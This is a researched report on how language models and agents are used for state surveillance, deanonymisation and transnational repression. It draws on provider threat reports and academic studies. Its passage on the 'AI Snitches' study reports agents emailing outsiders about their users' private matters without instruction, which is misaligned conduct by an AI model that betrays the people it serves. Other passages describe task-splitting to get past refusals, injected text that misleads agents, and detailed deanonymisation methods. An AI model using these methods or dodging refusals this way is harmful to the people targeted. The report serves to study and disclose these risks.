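In June, Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial surveillance platform aimed at social media users in Iran and the Gulf. It concluded that the work was done by or for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The operator gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each writer's location, political leaning and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with a confidence rating for each answer. The platform then produced briefings in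 formal Arabic, styled as government reports, that broke down opinion by Gulf nationality and suggested counter-arguments. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that the company had used the later stages of its surveillance process against real targets.

A second operation, which Anthropic links to the Chinese government, compiled files on religious figures. Its targets included Catholic cardinals in Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, the Tibetan administration in exile and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. One operator ran four lines of work at once. Claude read sources in several languages and filled in Chinese templates covering each person's activities related to China, scandals and *zhuashou*, or "grab handles", meaning anything that could be used to pressure them. Some targets were private citizens, including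 an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong, whom a team writing each file by hand might have skipped.

Anthropic writes in the chapter's introduction that a Chinese religious affairs unit once made up of many teams of analysts had shrunk to one office, which used an AI assistant to produce "thousands of investigations per month." In its account of the case itself, however, Anthropic gives no count and does not explain what an investigation is. Even 2,000 a month would mean 91 every working day. A single operator handling them all would have about five minutes for each, too little time to do more than skim a file.

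A third operation, also based in China, wrote briefings for officials about dissidents, ethnic minorities and foreign news coverage. The operator told Claude to act as a senior public opinion analyst serving the Chinese government. Claude scored each item for political sensitivity and rewrote it to follow terminology rules, such as putting "human rights violations" in quotation marks. Some briefings recommended enforcement that only a state could carry out.

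The pipeline handled between 15 and a little over 30 articles a day. It saved the work of translating, scoring and drafting, but hardly any reading, since one person could read 30 articles in two hours if each was 1,000 words long. The operator wrote a manual so that the pipeline could run every day with little supervision.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but not fundamentally changing whom governments target (Sabin, 2026, *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*). None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models, which are no longer needed to sort and summarise text.

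Threat reports are good evidence of what people asked a model to do, because the provider can read the requests. They are much weaker evidence of how common such work is, because Anthropic sees only what passes through Claude and can't see what a well-equipped agency does with its own model. Anthropic also chose which cases to publish, and any company has reasons to prefer striking cases that it stopped.

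Attribution is uncertain too. Anthropic has only medium confidence that a contractor, rather than a government body, ran the briefing operation. It bases its description of the religious affairs desk on the choice of targets, signs that the users were in China, and one user's statement that he was an information security officer for the Chinese state. Outsiders cannot inspect the accounts. The S2T case has some independent support, because the platform closely resembles one in a company brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories described in 2023. A provider rarely learns what happens to a file after the customer downloads it, so these cases don't show whether anyone lost a job or went to prison as a result.

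### Immigration enforcement in the United States

Public records show much more about what American agencies buy than about how they use it. Federal agencies buy bulk data from brokers, and ICE, the immigration police, has also bought tools for searching phone locations and social media. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, one of these tools, Tangles, can try to identify faces in pictures, rate the sentiment of a person's posts and put accounts on a watch list. ICE can query the data without a warrant.

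Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025) reported that procurement records in September 2025 showed a five-year, $5.7 million ICE contract for software from Zignal Labs, another social media monitoring company. The Tech Buzz (2025) reported that the system processes over 8 billion posts a day in more than 100 languages. At 40 tokens a post, having GPT-6 Luna read all of them would cost $11.7 million a year, about ten times what ICE pays. Zignal's other customers share the expense, but simpler software probably does most of the sorting, and a company can call its product "AI-driven" without having a language model read every post.

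ICE uses commercial language models to review, categorise and translate incoming tips, including those from the public, according to Tech Policy Press, which examined the Department of Homeland Security's inventory of its AI systems. The tools are built on technology from the data company Palantir. This is a modest clerical use, but it means that no tip has to go unread because there are too few staff or translators.

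ICE also has a much broader plan to monitor "all social media activities" in real time, with contractors providing daily summaries of "negative references to ICE". The stated purpose is to identify threats to the agency's work. Wilkins (2026) describes the plan in *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly*, summarising documents that the *Christian Science Monitor* and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, examined. A May 2025 document also lets contractors draw up psychological profiles, find users' exact locations and recover deleted posts, according to MATR's *UC Berkeley uncovers ICE's plans to surveil social media in real time* (2026). ICE then hired Amivero on an order worth up to $8.19 million, as the small outlet YAC News reported in *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026).

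A language model suits a request for "negative references" better than a keyword filter does, because the request defines its target by meaning. These documents set out what contractors may or should do, but they do not show how much of it contractors have done. There is some evidence of consequences. MATR mentions a content creator who received a written warning, and *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports a legal challenge on free speech grounds.

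Commentators fear more than this. MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026) suggested that agents could give an unskilled worker the abilities of a team of trained analysts, and the religious affairs desk in China makes that prediction believable. Techdirt's *How ICE's Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025) warned of a threat to civic participation in general. That is harder to test, because people who stop posting out of fear rarely say so.

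### Israeli and British intelligence

In 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the *Guardian*, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was training its own language model on intercepted Arabic. According to one source, the training text came to 100 billion words, partly from the calls and messages of Palestinians in the occupied territories. Three security sources confirmed that the model existed, and an officer who presented himself as the project's leader had spoken about it at a public conference. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not find out whether the army had started using it.

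The army built its own model because existing ones could handle formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects. OpenAI had also refused to let Unit 8200 install OpenAI's model on an internal network. Everyday conversations with no intelligence value became useful for training the model on how people actually talk. Like the Chinese laboratory, Unit 8200 had to pay to build a model before it could read messages cheaply. For some dialects, that is no longer necessary. Anthropic describes an operator who knew no Arabic and used Claude in 2026 to write convincing messages in Syrian dialect.

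The same investigation found that smaller language models were already transcribing calls, translating them into Hebrew and picking out people who express anger at the occupation or use words that suggest "troublemaking". Commanders in the West Bank no longer need to know Arabic or wait for the unit's translators, and can choose suspects from lists that keep growing. Intelligence sources said this had significantly increased the number of arrests. One said that people are sometimes arrested only because a commander wants 100 arrests a month in his area.

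This account relies on anonymous sources, and nobody has published arrest figures that would isolate the effect of the software. The army declined to answer specific questions and said that professionals oversee a rigorous process. Still, software that makes it easier to identify suspects could plausibly lead to more arrests. In most countries, a longer list of suspects soon exceeds what the police and courts can handle. But in the West Bank, soldiers already raid homes routinely, and the army can hold people without charge or trial for renewable six-month terms, so acting on each additional name takes little extra effort.

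Much less is known about Britain. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that intelligence agencies "appear to" use AI to make sense of large amounts of public and private data, and that the software can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships and identify targets. The campaign group had to infer this from leaked documents, procurement notices and officials' speeches. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, said publicly that they were using AI for tasks such as summarising and finding key information in masses of data. Their statement shows that the agencies use AI on intelligence material, but the agencies keep secret whose messages they read and what they look for. Privacy International's main complaint is that British rules on AI often exempt intelligence agencies.

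### Agents that report on their own users

Employers and schools increasingly issue computers with AI agents that summarise documents, answer email and organise files. Such an agent needs access to almost everything on the computer, so whoever controls its settings no longer has to pay separately to collect that data. Encryption gives little protection, because an agent with access to a messaging app can read messages after the app decrypts them.

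*AI Snitches Get Glitches* (Jeong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would report the people they work for. Its 303 scenarios were set in companies, schools and police forces. Each included five documents containing evidence of something reportable, five routine documents and a list of contacts. The reportable matters included serious ones, such as batteries that had burned customers, and private ones, such as looking for another job, political activity or religious affiliation. The researchers asked an agent only to summarise the files, but it could also send email.

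Agents running on six of the ten models sometimes made reports without being instructed to. Four of the six did so in only a small share of scenarios, GLM 5.1 in more than 35% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in more than 90%. The agents were most likely to report scenarios of serious public harm, where many people would want a human employee to speak up. But Gemini 3.1 Pro agents also sent outsiders many emails about the private scenarios. Some of these emails complained about the employer, because the agent had inferred that the organisation was spying on its staff and treated that as the misconduct.

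The researchers then had another model rewrite the agent's standing instructions to encourage reporting. After a few rounds of edits, which cost less than $12, almost all the models reported in more than 75% of scenarios. In a separate demonstration, they set up Anthropic's Claude Cowork as an academic supervisor might for a doctoral student, with a hidden instruction to pass on "career growth opportunities". When the student asked for a summary of outstanding tasks, the agent provided it, but also found a job offer from a company and told the supervisor about it.

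Jeong and colleagues wrote these scenarios themselves, and they note that there is no evidence yet of anyone using agents this way in the real world. An employer would have good reason to keep such use secret, and an employee could hardly check every file the agent opens or every message it sends. The researchers also found that users can resist by planting text in their own files, which can mislead the agent into sending no report, or so many alarming reports that they become useless. This defence works only if the user suspects that the agent is monitoring them.

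## Linking anonymous accounts to real people

A model that sorts posts by political content often returns only account names. The police can't visit a writer, and an employer can't dismiss her, without knowing who she is. A government that can order a platform or a phone company to identify its users may not need AI for this. But a foreign government, a private employer or a stalker usually has only what the writer has posted. Working out her name from those posts is called deanonymisation, or re-identification, and it used to take a skilled investigator hours.

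### Inferring traits from posts

Language models could infer facts about anonymous writers before anyone used them to find those writers' names. Robin Staab and colleagues established this line of work in 2023. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) describes an early attack in which a model inferred eight personal attributes from a pseudonymous user's posts. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats a well-known example, in which a blogger complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on her commute, mentions the price of "34d", and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. Hook turns are typical of Melbourne, 34D is a bra size, and the series first ran in 1990 and 1991, so the writer is probably a woman in Melbourne aged 45 to 50.

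Human analysts can make such inferences too, but *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) notes that models make them at a fraction of the cost and time. In its experiments, models infer private traits from the advertisements people are shown, which extends the method to people who post nothing.

A few posts usually reveal more about a person than the rest. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a profiler that traces each guess to the posts it was based on. Removing those posts reduced the profiler's success much more than removing the same number at random.

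Traits can identify an anonymous person when few people share them. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that ZIP code, sex and date of birth together uniquely identify about 87% of Americans.

### Four stages

The classic demonstration of deanonymisation used film ratings that Netflix had published without customers' names for a contest, the Netflix Prize. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some of these customers to public profiles on the film site IMDb by comparing films, scores and dates. Their method needed structured data, meaning tables in which the same columns describe everyone, and most of what people write online isn't organised that way.

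Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used language models to do the same with ordinary posts. Their method has four stages:

1. **Extract.** A model reads someone's posts and lists identifying details, for example that the writer teaches chemistry in Leeds, keeps bees and has twins.
2. **Search.** Software converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the candidates whose numbers are most similar.
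3. **Reason.** A stronger model compares the best candidates with the anonymous profile and picks one, or none.
4. **Calibrate.** The system scores its confidence in each match, and the attacker discards those below a chosen threshold.

The last stage trades precision against recall. Precision is the share of the system's identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of the people sought that it identifies correctly. A higher threshold produces fewer wrong identifications but misses more people.

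### What the tests found

In their first test, Lermen and colleagues skipped the separate stages and gave the whole task to an agent with web search. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then asked the agent who each person was. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Precision was therefore 90% (226 of 251) and recall was 67% (226 of 338).

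Each attempt to identify someone cost $1 to $4. Including failed attempts, each correct identification cost about $1.50 to $6. The agent identified only nine of 36 Reddit users who had asked for career advice, so each correct identification in that group cost between $4 and $16.

The agent also tried to identify real research participants. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with identifying details redacted. Lermen and colleagues chose 33 scientists who discussed their past research. The agent made 11 identifications, and the researchers judged nine correct. Nobody has confirmed those names, so this result is less certain than the Hacker News one.

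The staged method allowed larger tests. In one, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. In another, they separated 9,781 Reddit users' posts in a large film forum from their posts in several smaller ones, then tried to match the two sets using only opinions about films. In a third, they divided Reddit users' comments into two periods at least a year apart.

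| Test | Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | With reasoning added | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Reddit film forums | With reasoning added | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Reddit, two periods | All stages, ranking matches against each other | 67.3% | 38.4% |

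The reasoning stage matters most when the attacker can tolerate few mistakes. At 99% precision, it raised recall tenfold in the LinkedIn test. Search alone finds people who resemble the target, but a model can rule out someone who graduated in the wrong year.

The system did poorly on the film test because it had so little information to match. Nearly half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places, and at 90% precision the system matched 3.1% of them. Among those with ten or more films in common, it matched 48.1%. Somebody who writes a few anonymous posts is therefore much harder to identify than somebody who has kept an account for years.

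The table exaggerates the weakness of the older method, which was designed for ratings. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the original Netflix data in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, using pools of 1,000 customers. Given eight of a customer's ratings, the old method found the right record 98% of the time and an agent using GPT-5 did so 99% of the time. With only two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time, the old method 56% to 60%, and Claude 4.5 only 53%. On tidy data, the main gain from using agents is that nobody has to design an algorithm. The gain is larger on untidy text, where the old method hardly works.

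### Why real anonymous accounts are harder

People who link their Hacker News account to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. The researchers deleted the direct identifiers afterwards, but unlike a careful dissident, these users had never avoided mentioning their employer, city or hobbies. Splitting one account in two creates a different bias, because the same person wrote both halves under the same name for similar audiences. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that, for these reasons, their recall figures may be too high.

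Other tests on real data identified fewer people. Ko and colleagues identified ten people from 40 search histories that AOL released in 2006, but they had picked those 40 from about 1.6 million for their repeated references to places, jobs or unusual interests. They identified one person from 30 anonymised ChatGPT conversations.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) examined all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's collection, most of them with non-scientists. They found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up when they repeated the search. At $1 to $4 per attempt, each identification would cost $29 to $116, which an FBI agent earns in about half an hour to two and a half hours.

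Wen and Li also wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. Their best agents identified 47% to 48% of these people. If we count only confident answers, the agents identified about half of the professors on average but 6% of the actors. A professor's employer, subject and publications are online and together identify one person, whereas many actors share the same credits.

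Lermen and colleagues argue that precision, unlike recall, should carry over to real accounts, because a well-calibrated system will give no name when it lacks evidence. Wen and Li's results cast some doubt on this. In the real interviews, a small model confidently named 72 individuals, but only 42 of those identifications held up when the search was repeated. Some of the other 30 may have been right, and a stronger model might do better, but an attacker who ran the search only once could not have told which identifications would hold up.

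### Searching a whole country

Suppose a government has a file on each of its ten million adults and wants to know which of them owns a particular anonymous account. A larger pool contains more people who resemble the owner. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to these results:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

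Each tenfold increase in the pool lowers the share of account owners identified by about nine percentage points. On this trend line, the share is 45% for a million candidates, 36% for ten million and 27% for 100 million. If the trend holds, searching the whole country would identify more than a third of the owners, with about one wrong name for every nine correct ones. But this estimate extrapolates far beyond the largest pool tested, and it depends on the government's files being as informative as LinkedIn profiles.

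It also assumes that every account belongs to someone in the pool. If the government compares anonymous accounts with a list of 10,000 civil servants instead, most of the accounts will belong to somebody else. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this:

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)G)

Here π is the share of accounts whose owners are in the pool, and R is recall. Among accounts with owners in the pool, W is the share the system matches to the wrong person. Among the rest, G is the share it matches to anyone.

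Suppose a system correctly identifies 45% of the accounts whose owners are in its pool of candidates, and names the wrong person for 1% of accounts, whether or not the owner is in the pool. If every account's owner is in the pool, 98% of the names it gives are correct. That share falls to 82% if only one account in ten has its owner in the pool, and to 31% if only one in 100 does. The government can reduce wrong names by raising its confidence threshold, but it will then identify fewer people. A national register avoids most of this problem because it includes nearly everyone, but it also makes the pool much larger.

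Lermen and colleagues report that their system could still find about 9% of the owners at 90% precision when only one account in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is fragile because it depends on the system having made no wrong guesses among the 5,000 tested accounts without a match. Even one would have cut the calculated precision to about 4%. A system with a true error rate of up to about 0.06% could also make no mistakes in 5,000 attempts, and at a rate of 0.06%, fewer than 2% of the names would be correct.

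Cost also discourages a government from identifying everyone. Running the agent on ten million accounts at $1 to $4 each would cost $10 million to $40 million, compared with $1 million to read all their messages for a year, so it makes more sense to read everything first and identify only the accounts the model flags. Identification is getting cheaper. In Wen and Li's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 Flash read about 76,000 tokens and wrote about 8,600 per interview. Processing that much text at GPT-6 Luna's prices would cost about a cent, plus any fees for web searches.

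### Recognising a writer from one text

The newest models can sometimes name an author without searching. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference. The organisers had never published the reviews, so the model could not have memorised them. When it reported at least 25% confidence in an answer, it was right 87% of the time.

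It also identified the usernames behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. A username is not a legal name, but this could link a throwaway account to its owner's main account, where she may have revealed much more.

Whether a model can identify an anonymous writer from their prose depends on how much of their writing was in its training data. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the author of 92% of stories by writers it had rated as very familiar, and of none of the 91 stories by unknown authors. The method therefore puts journalists, academics and prolific bloggers at risk, but mostly fails against people who have published little.

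The journalist Kelsey Piper describes a small trial that found the same pattern in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 recognised her from 125 words of an unpublished column. Given text from a chat group, it could not identify the writer, a friend of Piper's who had published little, but it guessed Piper and another of the writer's friends, who were both in the group. A police officer who trusted such an answer could question a dissident's friends.

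### Photographs and files on named people

Pictures can also reveal where they were taken. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models that can process images. The models did poorly on generic street views but reached 61% accuracy on pictures like those people post on social media. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which OpenAI's o3 located privacy-sensitive photographs far more accurately than non-experts did.

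A picture's caption can matter more than the choice of model when AI is used to work out where the picture was taken. *AI Knows Where You Are* (Wang, Shao and Kim, 2025) found that models located Korean street scenes much more accurately when the captions contained revealing details. The models also tended to guess major cities, so they may misplace pictures from small towns.

Once an attacker has a name, an AI agent can compile a file on that person. Chen and colleagues gave an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro only the names and employers of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. It found about 96 facts per person, of which 93% were correct, for less than $3. In a second trial with 30 volunteers from varied backgrounds, the agent used one participant's tagged café visits, weekend posts and restaurant reviews to work out their weekly commute, the location of the family home and a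 rough level of income, none of which the participant had posted directly.

### Lower cost or greater skill?

Lermen and colleagues say that models threaten anonymity mainly by reducing cost, since a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues. They did not pay investigators to attempt the same cases, so their experiments cannot show whether they are right.

Chen and colleagues compared the agent with human experts, who spent 18 minutes on each scientist and found about 15 facts, all correct. At $20,000 a year for 2,000 hours, 18 minutes of work costs about $3, which is the most the agent cost. With Gemini, the agent took slightly longer than the experts but found six times as many facts, so it cost less per fact. However, each of its files contained about seven false statements. The agent's cost has probably fallen since. It used about 565,000 tokens per person, which would cost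 less than 30 cents at GPT-6 Luna's prices.

The claim about cost fits this kind of research well, but not Desai and colleagues' results. An editor may recognise a colleague's style, but nobody knows the prose of thousands of reviewers well enough to identify half of them from one text each. Models can now do this for authors with a large body of published work, which no investigator could do however much they were paid.

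### Can providers block it?

Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can prevent deanonymisation, because summarising, searching and ranking all look harmless on their own. Chen and colleagues found good evidence for this. Gemini 2.5 Pro's research mode refused every time they asked it to profile people, but when their agent gave the same model the work in small steps, it refused in only 3% of cases. They then added a standing instruction to refuse privacy-related tasks. Across four models and four kinds of step, the instruction blocked 7% of one kind of request to GPT-4o and nothing else.

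Wen and Li tried a similar approach on Anthropic's interviews and found 43 matches. Asking openly for names produced 42 of them, and splitting the work into steps that didn't mention identifying anyone still produced 27.

Instructions work better when the request is open. On a sample of Wen and Li's synthetic interviews, telling models to protect privacy reduced correct identifications from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it, and many of those answers described the person in detail. Such instructions can also obstruct legitimate work. In one of Ko and colleagues' tests, the instructions nearly stopped Claude 4.5 from linking records, but also cut its success at the user's task from 99% to 45%.

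Refusals also vary between model versions. In *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a minor internet writer reported that Opus 4.7 had named them, but Opus 4.8 never did and often refused to guess authors. A commenter said that Opus 4.8 had still recognised him from 500 words. By November 2026, Desai and colleagues found that models rarely refused.

A provider can also review all of an account's activity rather than single requests. Anthropic pieced together the surveillance operations in its September threat report this way, and the same kind of review could reveal somebody who keeps summarising strangers' posts and searching for matches. But this works only if the attacker uses a provider's service. Two of the five best performers on Wen and Li's synthetic interviews, GLM-5.3 Flash and Kimi K3, were open-weight models, which attackers can run themselves.

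## Building surveillance systems and running operations

A security service that wants to read every message or identify the owner of every anonymous account needs software that connects its data to a model and delivers the results to its officers. Writing that software used to take a team of engineers, whose pay is part of the fixed cost of surveillance. Other staff use the results to recruit people as informers, deceive them or frighten them into silence. AI agents can now do part of the work of both groups. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from threat reports by Anthropic and OpenAI.

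### One consultant and 25 million SIM cards

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the clearest case of a model doing engineers' work. A single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Mali's capital, Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform, Lakana 360, covers all three national mobile networks and about 25 million SIM cards, roughly one for every inhabitant.

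Lakana 360 collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It matches people against the national biometric register and keeps watch lists for particular areas. It can recognise someone's voice even after they switch SIM cards, and it can infer that people have met in secret. It also flags anyone who uses encryption or a VPN, a service that hides a person's internet traffic, so dissidents who protect their messages draw attention to themselves.

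An officer can enter any phone number and have a language model write an intelligence dossier on its user. If the model reads 100,000 tokens of records and messages and writes 2,000, a dossier would cost about 1.1 cents at GPT-6 Luna's prices. Writing one for every SIM card in the country would cost $275,000.

Malian law requires a court order for the disclosure of certain surveillance records. To get round this, the consultant had Claude turn off the warrant check in the dossier function by default, so officers can use the function without a court order. The platform keeps the data indefinitely.

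Anthropic does not estimate how many engineers the consultant replaced. If there were twenty, each paid $50,000 a year for two years, they would have cost $2 million, or eight cents per SIM card. Even a poor state could probably afford that for something it badly wanted. The Malian government could also have bought a platform from a commercial vendor. Saving money may therefore have mattered less than not needing the people. Twenty suitable engineers are hard to hire, and any of them might object or talk to a journalist. Vendors' secrets can leak too, as when reporters learned about S2T's surveillance product from a brochure in files leaked from the Colombian military. A lone consultant with a model avoids most of these risks, although this one relied on an American company that could read the requests.

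Anthropic banned the account, but the intelligence service had already installed the platform on its own premises with local models, so the ban did not affect it. Anthropic cites the US State Department and Human Rights Watch, which have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and members of civil society. It does not connect the platform to any particular arrest.

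### Two Iranian units and a shared case file

Anthropic banned 16 accounts that it links to two surveillance units in Iran. It has high confidence that both units were associated with paramilitary and domestic security bodies.

A provincial unit in the city of Qom used Claude to do its engineering work. Its main product was a Firefox extension disguised as a prayer-times utility, which a member of the unit used to harvest social media users' identities in bulk. The unit also built tools to find the person behind a messaging account or phone number, a fake web page to collect national identity details, and a bot that files mass complaints against Telegram accounts. Other officers then used these tools to profile Iranians. A name obtained from an account or phone record is much more reliable than one an agent infers from a person's posts.

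The other unit belonged to an organisation with seven departments and offices across the country's provinces. The unit used Claude mostly for analysis. After running 155,216 tweets through a program that maps connections between accounts, it named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. GPT-6 Luna could read those tweets for about 62 cents, assuming 40 tokens each. One person could have read them in eight weeks, so a determined office could have done this work without AI.

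Both units entered their findings into Arman, a central case management system that gathers files from the provinces. A person's file listed their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab labelled "action". One unit had Claude build a new web interface for Arman from the system's source code. The units shared no code or staff, but each separately used Claude to fix the same faults in Arman.

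This dull office work may help a security service more than a clever browser extension would. A service may hold damaging information about someone but fail to use it because it is in another province's files or the software is too hard to search. Fixing the software makes all the information officers have already collected more useful, at almost no extra cost.

The organisation claimed to have watched and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year, or about one in 14,000 of Iran's roughly 90 million people. That averages about four people a week in each of the country's 31 provinces. Anthropic does not say how many people the organisation profiled before it had Claude, so the figure does not show whether Claude increased its output. But it suggests that even a large organisation was still examining only a small number of people closely.

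Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped with much of the surveillance software. In another Iranian case in the same threat report, a user split malware projects into pieces that each looked like ordinary web development.

### Recruiting informers from a distance

Lakana 360 and Arman mainly hold information about people inside the country. Governments also pursue critics who have left, which is called transnational repression. Its methods range from online harassment to assault and murder, according to *How to Combat Transnational Repression* (2026) by the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates digital attacks on civil society. Digital methods let a state put pressure on people without sending security forces, so some researchers call them "threats from a distance", according to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, or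 ECNL (2026). But a government that wants to threaten or recruit exiles this way still needs staff who speak their language and know their community.

In the most developed operation of this kind that Anthropic found, a Chinese-speaking user who did not know Arabic tried to recruit informers in Syria. The operation ultimately targeted armed Uyghurs who had recently joined the new Syrian army, in units that the Chinese government designates as terrorist. The user looked for people who might have access to those units and offered to pay them for reports on the units.

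The user collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels using other software, then gave them to Claude. The model matched identities across platforms, mapped who knew whom, and turned the material into structured records in Chinese. It also profiled people who might be open to pressure because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned with the cause, and scored how approachable each person was.

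The user then exchanged messages with targets over several days. Claude drafted the messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived, and advised on what to say next. The user also had Claude play an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the messages for dialect, military vocabulary and their likely effect on the target. At the end, Claude formatted the results, probably for a case officer. Claude declined several requests for covert interrogation and for fake personas on a large scale.

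A model can greatly reduce the work of finding and persuading someone inside a military unit to inform on it, though it cannot be that informant itself. The operation in Syria would normally have needed a translator, an analyst and an officer who could pass for a local, at least in writing. Anthropic does not report whether anyone accepted the money offered.

Some of the leverage also depended on China's domestic security services. The user picked out targets who still had relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, and only those services could act on that information. A model can find out that a man in Syria has a sister in Xinjiang, but an officer still has to visit her. Dirks, Aljizawi and colleagues (2026), in *Response to request for information from the Research Directorate*, told Canada's refugee board that threats to relatives in China are a specific feature of how the Chinese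 government monitors its diaspora.

The same user planned to use bot networks and mass complaints to platforms in a campaign against Uyghur journalists abroad, especially those at the *Uyghur Post*. Anthropic found only the plan. It has low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than a member of it.

Groups that oppose a government can use the same methods. Anthropic removed an operation that it links to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition movement. The operators had an agent clone a real activist's personal Telegram account and read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style. The agent then posed as him in live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know. The operators also collected posts from over 500 social media channels, sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history, and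 used about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of individuals. A small movement could hardly have given this much attention to strangers' lives before. The profiles also endanger people in Iran, since anyone who steals them learns who has been talking to a banned group.

Agents may also reduce the consequences governments face when they are caught. Tech Policy Press' *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* warns that governments can deny responsibility by claiming that an agent acted on its own or was manipulated. States already use contractors for the same purpose.

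### Three hundred operators in one province

The largest known operation of this kind is "cyber special operations", a programme to silence critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a threat report from February, describes a ChatGPT account that OpenAI linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit periodic status reports on the programme, and from these OpenAI learned about far more than the user's own work.

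One report said that 300 operators in the user's province were working on such operations, and others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. OpenAI concludes that China employs at least hundreds of people for this work. The operators ran thousands of fake accounts, and the user described activity on more than 300 foreign platforms. A team of 300 in each of mainland China's 31 provinces and equivalent regions would total over 9,000 operators, but OpenAI does not make that estimate.

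The user mentioned over 100 tactics. Operators flooded critical discussions with irrelevant posts, stirred up quarrels among dissidents, and targeted their families and mental health. To silence the dissident Hui Bo on X, they reportedly provoked him into arguing with abusive accounts, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. They also created dozens of accounts that looked like his, so people searching for him would find the wrong one. In another case, they falsely announced the death of the dissident Jie Lijian with an obituary and photographs of a gravestone.

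Operators combined this with offline pressure. Inside China, police arrested and interrogated a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. The user also described officers making false accusations to suspects' employers or landlords. Plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives, then circulated photos of the posters as if local people had put them up. Abroad, operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident that his or her public statements had broken the law. They also forged US county court documents to persuade a platform to remove material, but did not complete that attempt.

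Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of influence operations, called the campaign "industrialized" at a press briefing reported in NTD's *A CCP Official Turned to ChatGPT for Help*.

The operators also used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. According to the user, they mostly ran open-weight models locally, and the province's teams had tried several, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead.

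OpenAI could not verify everything in the status reports, and officials have reason to exaggerate to their superiors. Outside evidence supports some of the claims. Voice of America's Chinese service reported the false obituaries in 2023, and X had restricted Hui's account by November 2025. OpenAI also found the rare hashtag from the Takaichi plan on several platforms. In 2023, US prosecutors accused Chinese police officers of using fake accounts to harass critics in the United States.

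Much of the campaign failed as propaganda. One unit recorded over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) received more than 300 shares or comments. None of the Takaichi videos that OpenAI found on YouTube had more than four views.

### Why one person is enough in some cases and not in others

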